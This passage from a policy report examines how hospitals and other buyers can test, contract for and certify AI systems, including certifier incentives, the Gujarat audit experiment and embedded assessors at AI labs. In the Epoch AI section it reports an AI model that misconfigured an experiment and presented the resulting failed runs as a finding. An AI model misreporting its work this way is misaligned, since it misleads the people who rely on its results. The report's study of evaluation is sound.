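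where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Here it is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. The table shows why this is low. When the first assessor fails a system, the second fails it only half the time, so a provider with a weak product has a good chance of passing if it gets the other assessor.

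Kappa also depends on how many systems the assessors pass. If each passed half of them and they still agreed on 80%, kappa would be 0.6. Kappa is therefore best reported with the full table. For a rubric with five levels, weighted kappa is more suitable, because it treats a disagreement between 75% and 100% as less serious than one between 0% and 100%.

Kuehnert and colleagues had two experts in AI governance and evaluation score the FactSheets independently and then settle their disagreements by discussion. The paper reports the scores the two experts agreed on, which give little idea of how often two procurement officers working alone would agree. Free-text answers such as those in the FactSheet probably leave more room for disagreement than the Canadian questions, where each answer has a fixed number of points, though two people can also disagree about which fixed answer is true.

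A single hospital will rarely buy enough systems to estimate kappa precisely. Even with the 100 systems above, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.13 to 0.62. The hospital can still have two people score each product separately and keep their first scores. If they often disagree about a criterion, its wording is probably unclear. The hospital could then replace "similar hospitals", for instance, with "general hospitals where the average age of patients is within five years of ours". Discussion can settle a disagreement about one product, but a clearer definition also helps the people who assess the next one.

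### What the contract adds

The rubric records what the hospital knew about the system before it signed, and the contract can require the provider to maintain the performance it records. If the alert passed because it caught at least 70% of deteriorations while flagging no more than 20% of admissions, the contract can state those limits, the alert threshold and how the hospital will measure the results.

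The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, has a new clause for language models that illustrates such terms. It took effect on 19 October 2026, with some changes that industry groups had requested, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). Formal rulemaking will follow. The contractor must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). This is weaker than the accuracy requirements a hospital would want, because a contractor could meet it and still deliver a model that is often wrong.

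**Audit rights** let the buyer repeat its checks after purchase. Under the GSA clause, the government can run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses, and can suspend use at any time. To recheck the alert, the hospital would need permission to rerun its test and access to records of past alerts. It should check the licence for both before signing. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat advises departments to consider whether licences and trade secrets restrict their ability to test a product.

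**Notice of changes** lets the buyer know when an earlier result may no longer hold. The GSA clause gives contractors seven calendar days to report a material change that makes the model noticeably more biased, less safe or less accurate, and 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). But the contractor has to recognise that a change made the model worse. If an update to the alert improved its average accuracy but missed more patients over 80, the provider might see nothing to report. The hospital should therefore ask for notice of every new version.

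Notice is more useful if the buyer has time to act on it. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, notes that the GSA clause combines notice with access to the successor model and testing by the buyer. Zava recommends this structure for private contracts, though a private buyer may not have the GSA's bargaining power. Smaller public buyers can draft from the template vendor agreement that the GovAI Coalition publishes alongside its FactSheet.

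The GSA clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, including those users accept by clicking a button. Without a similar clause, a hospital could negotiate a right to be told about new versions and then lose that right when someone accepts the provider's standard terms during installation.

**The right to leave** helps a buyer enforce the other terms. OMB tells agencies to state that the relevant requirements are material to eligibility and payment, so that an agency can end the contract if a provider refuses to correct a violation. Leaving can still be expensive. The GSA clause caps a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the order's value when the government ends the order for cause. If removing the system cost $150,000 on a $400,000 order, the contractor would owe at most $100,000 and the agency would pay the rest. A hospital that leaves also needs its data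 back in a usable format and enough time to return to its previous way of monitoring patients.

The contract should also set a date for the review in step 8, since the provider may have to supply data or access. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews when a system affects many people, has a high impact level or works in conditions that change quickly. A deterioration alert on a busy ward could meet all three criteria.

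## What buyers are able to check

A hospital gains little from a right to test the deterioration alert if it has too few patient records or nobody to analyse them. Most of the evidence on buyers' ability to run such tests comes from US hospitals. The American Hospital Association surveys them every year about information technology, and since 2023 has asked whether they evaluate their predictive models.

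### Testing in US hospitals

In the 2023 survey, about 65% of hospitals used predictive models connected to their electronic health records. Nong and colleagues analysed the answers in *Health Affairs* in 2025. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own health system's data and 44% had tested them for bias, according to Healthcare Dive. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) compared the 2023 answers with those from 2024.

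| Share of hospitals with predictive models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Checked at least a few models after introducing them | Not asked | 79% |
| Checked all or most models after introducing them | Not asked | 58% |

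Nong's figures are close to the 2023 shares for hospitals that tested all or most of their models, so they probably leave out hospitals that tested only a few. The share of hospitals doing any testing barely changed in 2024, but the hospitals that did test tested more of their models.

Few hospitals said they did no testing, but in 2024, 15% answered "don't know" about accuracy and 21% about bias. The survey is meant for the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT. If that person doesn't know whether anyone tested a model, the nurses who respond to its alerts probably don't know either.

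The percentages may also overstate how much checking hospitals do. Hospitals reported the figures themselves, and only 51% responded in 2024, though Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this. A hospital that looked at a few dozen records counts the same as one that analysed thousands. A hospital that belongs to a group might also count a test on another hospital's patients, which would be a poor guide if performance varies as much as it did across the seven campuses in Edelson and colleagues' study.

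Large, urban and group-owned hospitals were more likely to test. They also use more AI. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in a group had predictive models, compared with 37% of independent ones. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that in Nong's analysis, hospitals that built their own models tested more often than those that used models from their records vendor. Safety requires the reverse, because a hospital that bought its model has more to find out than one that built its own and already knows how it works. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from their records vendor.

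The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists several reasons Nong and colleagues suggested for not testing: cost, a lack of technical skill, no financial incentive, underestimating the harm, and a belief that nobody requires it. The survey did not establish which of these matters most, and they call for different remedies. A legal duty to test would change the behaviour of a hospital that saw no need to, but would do little for one without an analyst.

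In 2024, 66% of hospitals had a committee or task force accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and 41% made IT staff accountable. A committee can decide to test an alert, but it needs someone who can extract the records and match each alert to what happened to the patient.

The amount of work is also growing. Richwine, Everson and Nong found that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier (*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, 2026). Hospitals that used AI applied it to an average of nine of the 16 purposes in the survey. A hospital with nine uses needs at least nine tests, because testing the deterioration alert doesn't show how well the software that drafts discharge summaries works.

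### City governments and small firms

City governments have some of the same difficulties. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees who oversee technology or purchasing in seven US cities. Five of the cities could not develop their own AI, so they depended on what vendors offered. The employees said they had less information than vendors and little leverage over them, and were unsure how to share the work of overseeing a system after purchase.

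Cities buy AI under the same rules they use for pencils and school buses. Those rules tie scrutiny to price, so staff can get a cheap or free AI tool without the checks required for a large contract. But price is a poor measure of software's risk. A free chatbot that a caseworker uses to summarise child-welfare files could do more harm than an expensive system for scheduling road repairs.

The study cannot show how common these problems are, because Johnson and colleagues found their first four cities through professional contacts and their sample leaned towards large cities. Smaller local governments, which are far more numerous, probably have fewer specialists and less bargaining power.

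There is little survey data on whether small firms test the AI they buy, but their size limits what they can check in some ways. A hypothetical firm that fills five jobs a year with help from software that ranks applicants would see the work of only 100 recruits in 20 years. It would never learn how the applicants it rejected would have done. A small firm also has little chance of persuading a large provider to change a standard contract or hand over test data.

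### How many patients a test needs

To estimate what share of deteriorating patients the alert catches, known as its sensitivity, a hospital can use only the patients who did deteriorate. The number it needs is roughly

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / d²

where *s* is the expected sensitivity and *d* the margin of error at 95% confidence. For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of five percentage points, this gives the 246 patients mentioned earlier for a prospective test. If patients deteriorate in 7% of stays, the hospital needs about 3,500 stays (246 / 0.07).

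The table turns the calculation round, to show what hospitals of different sizes could learn from a year of records.

| Stays in a year | Patients who deteriorate (7%) | Margin of error around 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 35 | ±13 points |
| 1,500 | 105 | ±8 points |
| 3,500 | 245 | ±5 points |
| 15,000 | 1,050 | ±2 points |

A rural hospital with 25 beds, half of them occupied, and an average stay of four days has about 1,140 stays a year. It would need about three years to collect 246 cases of deterioration. If it sends its sickest patients elsewhere and only 3% of the rest deteriorate, it would need more than seven years, and the provider would probably have replaced the model by then.

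A small hospital can still discover that an alert is very bad. Suppose its rubric requires the alert to catch at least 70% of deteriorating patients, and the alert catches 12 of the 35 in a year's records. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 51%, so the alert almost certainly fails. If it catches 28 of the 35, the interval runs from about 64% to 90%. The hospital has no reason to reject the alert, but it has not shown that the alert meets the requirement.

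The hospital can measure the number of alerts much more precisely, because every stay counts towards the estimate. If the alert flags 18% of 500 stays, the margin of error is about three percentage points. A ward manager can use that figure to work out whether the nurses on duty could respond.

Hospital staff can detect some faults without a large sample. If the hospital's laboratory reports a result in different units from those the software expects, one patient's record may be enough to reveal the error. Staff can also time how long a new blood result takes to reach the alert. A provider or certifier could not discover a unit mismatch or a delay without access to the hospital's systems.

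Comparing two good products is much harder. A hospital would need about 1,090 cases for each alert, or 15,600 stays, to distinguish an alert that catches 80% of cases from one that catches 75%, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Running both alerts on the same patients would reduce the number of cases needed, but a small hospital would still struggle to choose between them on accuracy.

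Tests for bias have the same problem, because they divide the cases into groups. If a fifth of the 246 patients who deteriorate are over 80, the hospital has about 49 cases to judge how well the alert works for them, and the margin of error grows to 11 points. This may be one reason fewer hospitals test for bias than for accuracy.

The formula also assumes that the hospital knows which patients deteriorated. To find the ones the alert missed, staff must also check the stays it did not flag. At ten minutes a record, reading 3,500 records would take one person about 15 working weeks. A hospital can instead define deterioration by events it already records electronically, such as a transfer to intensive care or a death. An analyst can then search all the records at once, but will miss patients who got worse and never left the ward.

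### The Epic sepsis model

A local test can reveal that a model performs worse than its vendor reported, and the best-known example is Epic's sepsis model. Hundreds of US hospitals used it to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from December 2018 to October 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63, well below the range Epic had reported.

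The researchers also counted what would have happened with an alert threshold of 6.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| **Not flagged** | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| **Total** | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis, and about one alert in eight was correct. Many of the correct alerts would have added little because clinicians had already started treatment. Only 183 of the 843 correctly flagged patients had not received antibiotics promptly. Staff would therefore have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whom the alert might have helped.

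Epic objected that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital does before it turns the model on. A different threshold would have changed the numbers in the table but not the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. The study covered only one academic hospital, although Patel and colleagues' pooled figure of 0.65 suggests that Michigan's result was not unusual.

In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on the order may come too late to help. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it.

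Local training may make the model fit each hospital better, but it makes tests done at other hospitals less informative because two hospitals no longer run quite the same model. Small hospitals have the fewest cases for both training and testing. The 25-bed hospital above would have about 80 sepsis cases a year if its rate matched Michigan's.

The Michigan researchers had far more data and expertise than most buyers, but the problem was large enough to find with less. With a sensitivity of 33%, the model would have caught about 12 of the 35 cases in a hospital with 500 stays, which is the failing result in the earlier example. Many hospitals had enough patients to notice that the model missed most sepsis cases, provided someone compared its alerts with patient records.

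### Epoch AI's test on its own work

A hospital can check a sepsis alert against patients' diagnoses, but it often has no single right answer to check generative AI output against. According to Richwine and colleagues, 73% of US hospitals used AI in 2025 to write clinical notes from recordings of consultations. A hospital has to decide what a good note contains before it can test such a product.

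Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested whether AI models could do its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October test, which used tasks that staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The researchers graded each result against the rubric they would apply to a human employee, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand over the task. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the test covered 11 tasks and six models.

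The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric items on average. Hong and colleagues counted this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. It capped their output length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models. A buyer who read only the polished report could have missed the mistake.

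In November, Hong (2026) reported results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Again, none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they were roughly level at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. An organisation with work like Epoch's would have had little reason to prefer either model based on the index alone, but the test results would have given it a clear reason to prefer Claude Fable 5.2.

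The exact size of the gap is less certain. In a test of 11 equally weighted tasks, scoring 100% instead of 0% on one task raises a model's average by about nine points, so a 17-point gap could come from only two tasks. Another organisation might see a different gap, or one in the opposite direction, because its work and standards are different.

Epoch is not a typical buyer, since designing and reviewing AI tests is its business. But its test was informative in large part because its staff knew their own work, including what a finished chart should look like and which experimental results to distrust. A hospital has staff who know clinical notes equally well, and they could list what a note must include and check a sample of notes against the recordings.

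The sample needs to be larger than most people would guess. If clinicians find no dangerous errors in 50 notes, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. After *n* notes without a dangerous error, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is approximately 3/*n*. The hospital would therefore need to check about 300 notes and find no dangerous errors to be reasonably sure that fewer than one in 100 contains one.

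### Whether buyers can judge AI

Sceptics of buyer assessment can point out that small hospitals have too few cases, cities lack staff and leverage, and many organisations do not test everything they already use. Hospitals would also waste effort if every one of them looked for the same flaw. After the Michigan study showed that the sepsis model ranked patients poorly, other hospitals had good reason to doubt the model without repeating the work.

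When a hospital buys an AI system, only the hospital can evaluate how staff respond to an alert, how quickly data reach the system and how many warnings a ward can handle. Outsiders can measure the system's accuracy if the hospital gives them its records. Hospitals already have these records, but many would need help using them to measure accuracy.

The evidence suggests that small buyers can detect gross failures, measure the workload and check the connections to their own systems. They usually cannot estimate sensitivity precisely, compare two good products or rule out bias against a small group. They need studies from elsewhere for those questions, but even a few local cases can improve on an outside average.

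In a hypothetical example, outside studies show that an alert catches 80% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of seven points between hospitals. A small hospital finds that the alert catches 24 of its 35 cases, or 69%, with a standard error of about eight points. The two figures are usually combined by weighting each by the inverse of its squared uncertainty, which gives an estimate of about 75%. Its margin of error is about ten points, compared with 15 for the hospital's data alone. The 35 local cases get 44% of the weight however many patients the outside studies included, because those studies cannot show where this hospital falls in the range.

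The calculation works only if the outside hospitals are reasonably similar and the provider has not selected the best results. It also requires someone who can do it. A hospital without an analyst might meet this requirement by pooling its cases with those of neighbouring hospitals.

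## Who pays the assessor and how that affects the verdict

A hospital with too few cases to measure its alert's sensitivity needs evidence from elsewhere, and the provider has usually paid for that evidence. Providers pay, and usually choose, the certifiers that audit their management systems and the notified bodies that assess their products. A certifier that fails too many clients can lose them to a competitor. US providers also pay the FDA to review a 510(k), but they cannot take a weak submission to another agency.

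### When an unfounded pass pays

A certifier gains from passing a product that it should have failed if

g > q × L

where *g* is what it gains from the unfounded pass, *q* is the chance that someone exposes it, and *L* is the business it would then lose. Suppose, using invented figures, that *g* is $50,000 and *L* is $2 million. Cheating then pays on average unless *q* is above 2.5% (50,000 / 2,000,000).

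The certifier's gain can be a bribe, but it can also be next year's fee, other work for the same client, or the money saved by skipping tests. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) gives examples of the last two. The accounting firm Andersen allegedly obtained lucrative extra work from the energy company Enron while approving its false accounts. In 2002 the German government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle because a laboratory had carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE (mad cow disease), mainly to cut costs.

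For a deterioration alert, the chance of exposure, *q*, could easily be below 2.5%. Someone has to notice that the alert misses too many patients, then establish that the certifier should have known. If the chance of the first is 20%, and the chance of the second is 10% once the first has happened, *q* is 2%.

A certifier that already cheats also has less reason to stop. Suppose *q* is 3%. A single unfounded pass then brings in $50,000 but carries an expected loss of $60,000, so it is unprofitable. Twenty unfounded passes bring in $1 million, and the chance that someone exposes at least one of them is about 46% (1 − 0.97²⁰). Because the certifier can lose its $2 million of business only once, its expected loss is about $910,000, which makes the twenty passes profitable overall.

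The condition describes a certifier that cares only about money. Most auditors probably also want to do their job properly. Strausz notes that cases of capture, in which the certifier sells its verdict, are relatively rare, but this is weak reassurance because the public only learns about cases that someone exposes.

### What theory predicts about certifiers

Even an honest certifier may not tell buyers much. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that a monopoly certifier can earn the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard.

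A certifier paid by providers can earn more by revealing less. Suppose products are worth anything from 0 to 100 to buyers, with every value equally likely, and only the provider knows the value. The certifier offers every provider the same certificate, which reveals only that the provider bought it. Buyers assume that a product without a certificate is worthless, so every provider wants one. Certified products then sell for their average value of 50, and the certifier can charge almost all of that as its fee. If it published exact values instead, providers of poor products would not pay to have them revealed. It would then earn the most by charging 25 and certifying the better half of the market, for an average of 12.5 across all products, certified or not.

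Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. His result matters most where a certifier writes its own scheme and so decides what the certificate reveals. A hospital that receives only a pass can ask for the test results behind it, and can learn something from a refusal.

Strausz considered a certifier that might sell its verdict. In his model, buyers discover a product's true quality after using it and never again trust a certifier that lied. With a fee of 25, a provider whose product is not worth certifying can sell it for 25. With a false top rating it could sell for 100, so it would pay a bribe of up to 75. The certifier stays honest only if its future business is worth more than that bribe:

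λ(1 − p) ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × (1 − 2p)(p − c)

Here *p* is the fee and *c* the cost of an assessment, both as fractions of 100. The certifier gets a share *λ* of the bribe's value, and *δ* is how much it values a profit one period later compared with the same profit now. The table assumes that assessments cost nothing and that the certifier gets the full value of the bribe.

| Fee | Share of products certified | Average profit per period | Largest bribe | Periods of profit the bribe is worth |
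|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 8.0 | 90 | 11.3 |
| 25 | 50% | 12.5 | 75 | 6.0 |
| 29 | 42% | 12.2 | 71 | 5.8 |

A certifier earns the most profit at a fee of 25 but is least tempted to cheat at 29. Honest certification can therefore require a higher fee than a monopolist would choose. Competition makes honesty harder because it lowers fees and leaves each certifier with less future business to protect. If two certifiers shared the market equally at a fee of 25, the same bribe would be worth 12 periods of profit to each of them instead of six.

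Competition can therefore make certificates more informative in one model and certifiers less honest in the other. Strausz's model probably overstates the effect of reputation for AI, because a hospital often cannot tell, even after years of use, whether its alert works. Changing only the number of certifiers is unlikely to solve both problems. Another option, which researchers have tried in a field experiment, is to change who chooses and pays them.

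### The Gujarat audit experiment

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

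The old system already had the kinds of safeguards that certification schemes use. Auditors needed technical qualifications and fresh approval every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

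The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a system with four changes:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each factory an auditor, and the factory had to use it.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, which was enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements at the same places, typically about ten days later and without warning.
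- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also checked a sample of factories under the old system, where the auditors did not expect checks. The table shows how many readings for particulate matter, an air pollutant, fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

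| | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of particulate readings as over the limit, when the true share was 59%. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution when the factory had not chosen them, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better auditors.

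About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because they discharged cleaner water. The fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of the overall difference, which shrinks to 0.14 or 0.11 if the most extreme readings are capped.

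The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Honest reports changed behaviour where a bad report had serious consequences. The regulator had threatened to close factories or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

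Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but it began at the same time for all the factories under the new system. They also warn that back-checkers could start colluding with auditors over a longer period. They tentatively estimate an extra cost of $1,300 per factory and a benefit of $7,300, based mostly on uncertain assumptions about the damage pollution does.

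### What AI assessment could copy

**Back-checks** are probably the easiest part to copy, because a stored version of an alert will produce the same scores from the same records, whereas a factory's emissions can change in ten days. If a certifier reports that the alert caught 80% of deteriorating patients, a second laboratory can rerun the test to check that figure. It could also use new records, in case the certifier chose ones that favored the alert. If the laboratory rechecks 20% of assessments and detects half of the unfounded passes it examines, *q* rises by ten percentage points, which alone would make cheating unprofitable in the earlier example.

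Central payment requires someone to collect the money and set the fee. A regulator could charge every provider the same amount for the same kind of system. The fee has to cover the work involved, since a low one encourages certifiers to be less thorough. A hospital can already check how thorough an assessment was by asking how many days the certifier spent on it and whether the certifier ran any tests itself.

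Random assignment is harder because few certifiers may be competent to assess clinical AI. If there are only two, a provider soon learns what each one accepts. Even so, having a regulator choose between them would stop the provider from dropping the stricter one. The EU has taken a small step in this direction. For systems its AI Office oversees, the provider still pays the notified body but appears unable to choose it.

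**Paying certifiers for accuracy** requires a correct answer to compare their verdicts with. Pollution can be measured and compared with a legal limit, but "appropriate" human oversight can't. A regulator could base pay only on how well certifiers assess measurable criteria, such as a system's accuracy or false-alarm rate, but they would then have a reason to concentrate on those criteria and neglect the more subjective ones.

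### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

The PIP breast implant scandal shows how little a certifier may have to check. PIP, a French company, sold implants around the world and for years filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel described in its approved documents. Its notified body was the German certifier TÜV Rheinland.

EU law at the time required TÜV Rheinland to assess PIP's quality system, examine the design documents and inspect the company periodically. The law allowed surprise visits and product tests but did not set a minimum number of either. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It did not inspect the company's business records or have the implants tested. PIP concealed the industrial gel from the auditors, and French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

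A German patient sued the certifier, arguing that it would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had checked delivery notes and invoices. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But a body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The German Federal Court of Justice then rejected the patient's claim. In a separate case in 2020, the same court held that notified bodies can in principle be liable to patients.

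French courts reached conflicting decisions. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, in 2015, but France's highest civil court overturned that ruling in 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. PIP's founder had already received a prison sentence for fraud, and the certifier maintained that it was one of his victims.

An honest certifier could have missed the fraud by doing only what the law clearly required, so the case does not show that TÜV Rheinland sold its verdict. But payment by the manufacturer may discourage optional checks, since they cost money and annoy the client. The EU's 2017 medical-device regulation made some of these checks compulsory. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples. A software provider could do the equivalent of using the wrong silicone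 by submitting one model for assessment and shipping another. An assessor can detect this only by examining the copy that hospitals receive.

Making certifiers pay for their mistakes may reduce trust in what they certify, even though it raises the cost of an unfounded pass. In a theoretical model, Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston (*Buying Truth in a Competitive Market*) found that greater liability for certifiers reduced outsiders' trust in certified statements when organisations needed certification whatever it cost. Liability for the organisation that made the false statement increased trust. For AI, this suggests that a hospital should use the contract to hold the provider to its claims, even when a certifier has confirmed them.

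### Assurance levels and other sources of money

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits for the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The audits could cover the model behind a chatbot that summarises patients' notes, but would not cover the deterioration alert. Auditors would see confidential information and examine the whole company, including how it protects its models from theft and uses them internally.

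Because audits differ in how much they rely on the company's word, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice and their recommended minimum for frontier AI. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more confidential information and a wider view of the company's risks, with less reliance on its statements. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
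- **AAL-3** would require the auditor to take still fewer assumptions for granted. It is not yet feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter. It is not feasible yet either.

From an accurate certificate for PIP on this kind of scale, surgeons would have learned that the auditor had not ruled out deception. A hospital could similarly use the level on a certificate for the alert to see whether the certifier had run its own tests or only read the provider's test results.

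To protect auditors' independence, the proposal calls for auditors to disclose their financial ties, for standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and for waiting periods when staff move between auditors and AI companies. It also recommends work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. Some of its contributors come from organisations that assess AI companies, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits, though that does not make their arguments wrong.

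Every alternative source of money creates a problem of its own.

| Who pays | What improves | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All providers, through a common fund | No single client can cut off the assessor's income | Someone has to set the fees and choose the assessors |
| Government | Assessors don't need to please providers | Budgets and priorities change with politics |
| Donors | Assessors can work without a fee | Donors may have interests in the industry or stop giving |
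| Buyers or insurers | The payer bears some of the cost of a bad verdict | Each can wait for another to pay |

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. An assessor with that much money can afford to lose a client, as long as its donors don't depend on that client's success.

*Certification in Concentrated Markets* (Stahl and Strausz, 2012) argues that sellers should initiate certification, which is a reason to hesitate before making buyers pay for it. A seller's request for an assessment signals confidence in the product, whereas a buyer's request only serves to inspect it. In the paper's model, society is better off when the seller initiates certification. This conclusion applies "all other things equal", a condition that fails when the seller can pick a lenient certifier. The Gujarat system suggests a compromise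 in which the provider requests and funds the assessment but someone else chooses the assessor.

### Assessors inside AI companies

In autumn 2026 two leading AI companies began to let outside assessors work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. Six METR people work there using company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

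Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail, which allows a comparison with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | A handful of models, selected internal evaluations and other records |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls the text but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
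| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |

Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI had to approve Transluce's staff for the pilot and decides whether to grant any requests they make for more access. Disputes can go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted findings.

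OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) considers the assessors credible and their work valuable, but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment.

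Transluce is not accepting payment for the pilot, but it still depends on OpenAI, which covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. The two also plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with terms still to be agreed. An assessor that wants to be invited back can have a reason to soften its report even if it earns nothing. In the incentive condition, *g* would then be future access instead of money.

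One protection is the right to report what the company refused. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI approved or declined and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research, which has six people working at OpenAI for four months, negotiated a similar right to explain its limits in public (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Readers can then tell whether an assessor found no problem or could not look. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but the public may need to know how long a problem existed before the company fixed it.

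Anthropic has a more direct financial tie to another of its assessors. In September it announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work but acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it could have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading AI company. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

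Anthropic had already worked with METR on several reviews of its risk reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned a report from February 2026, drew partly on non-public evidence, including five passages redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to indicate which of its conclusions rested on this evidence, which helps readers see where they have to take its word.

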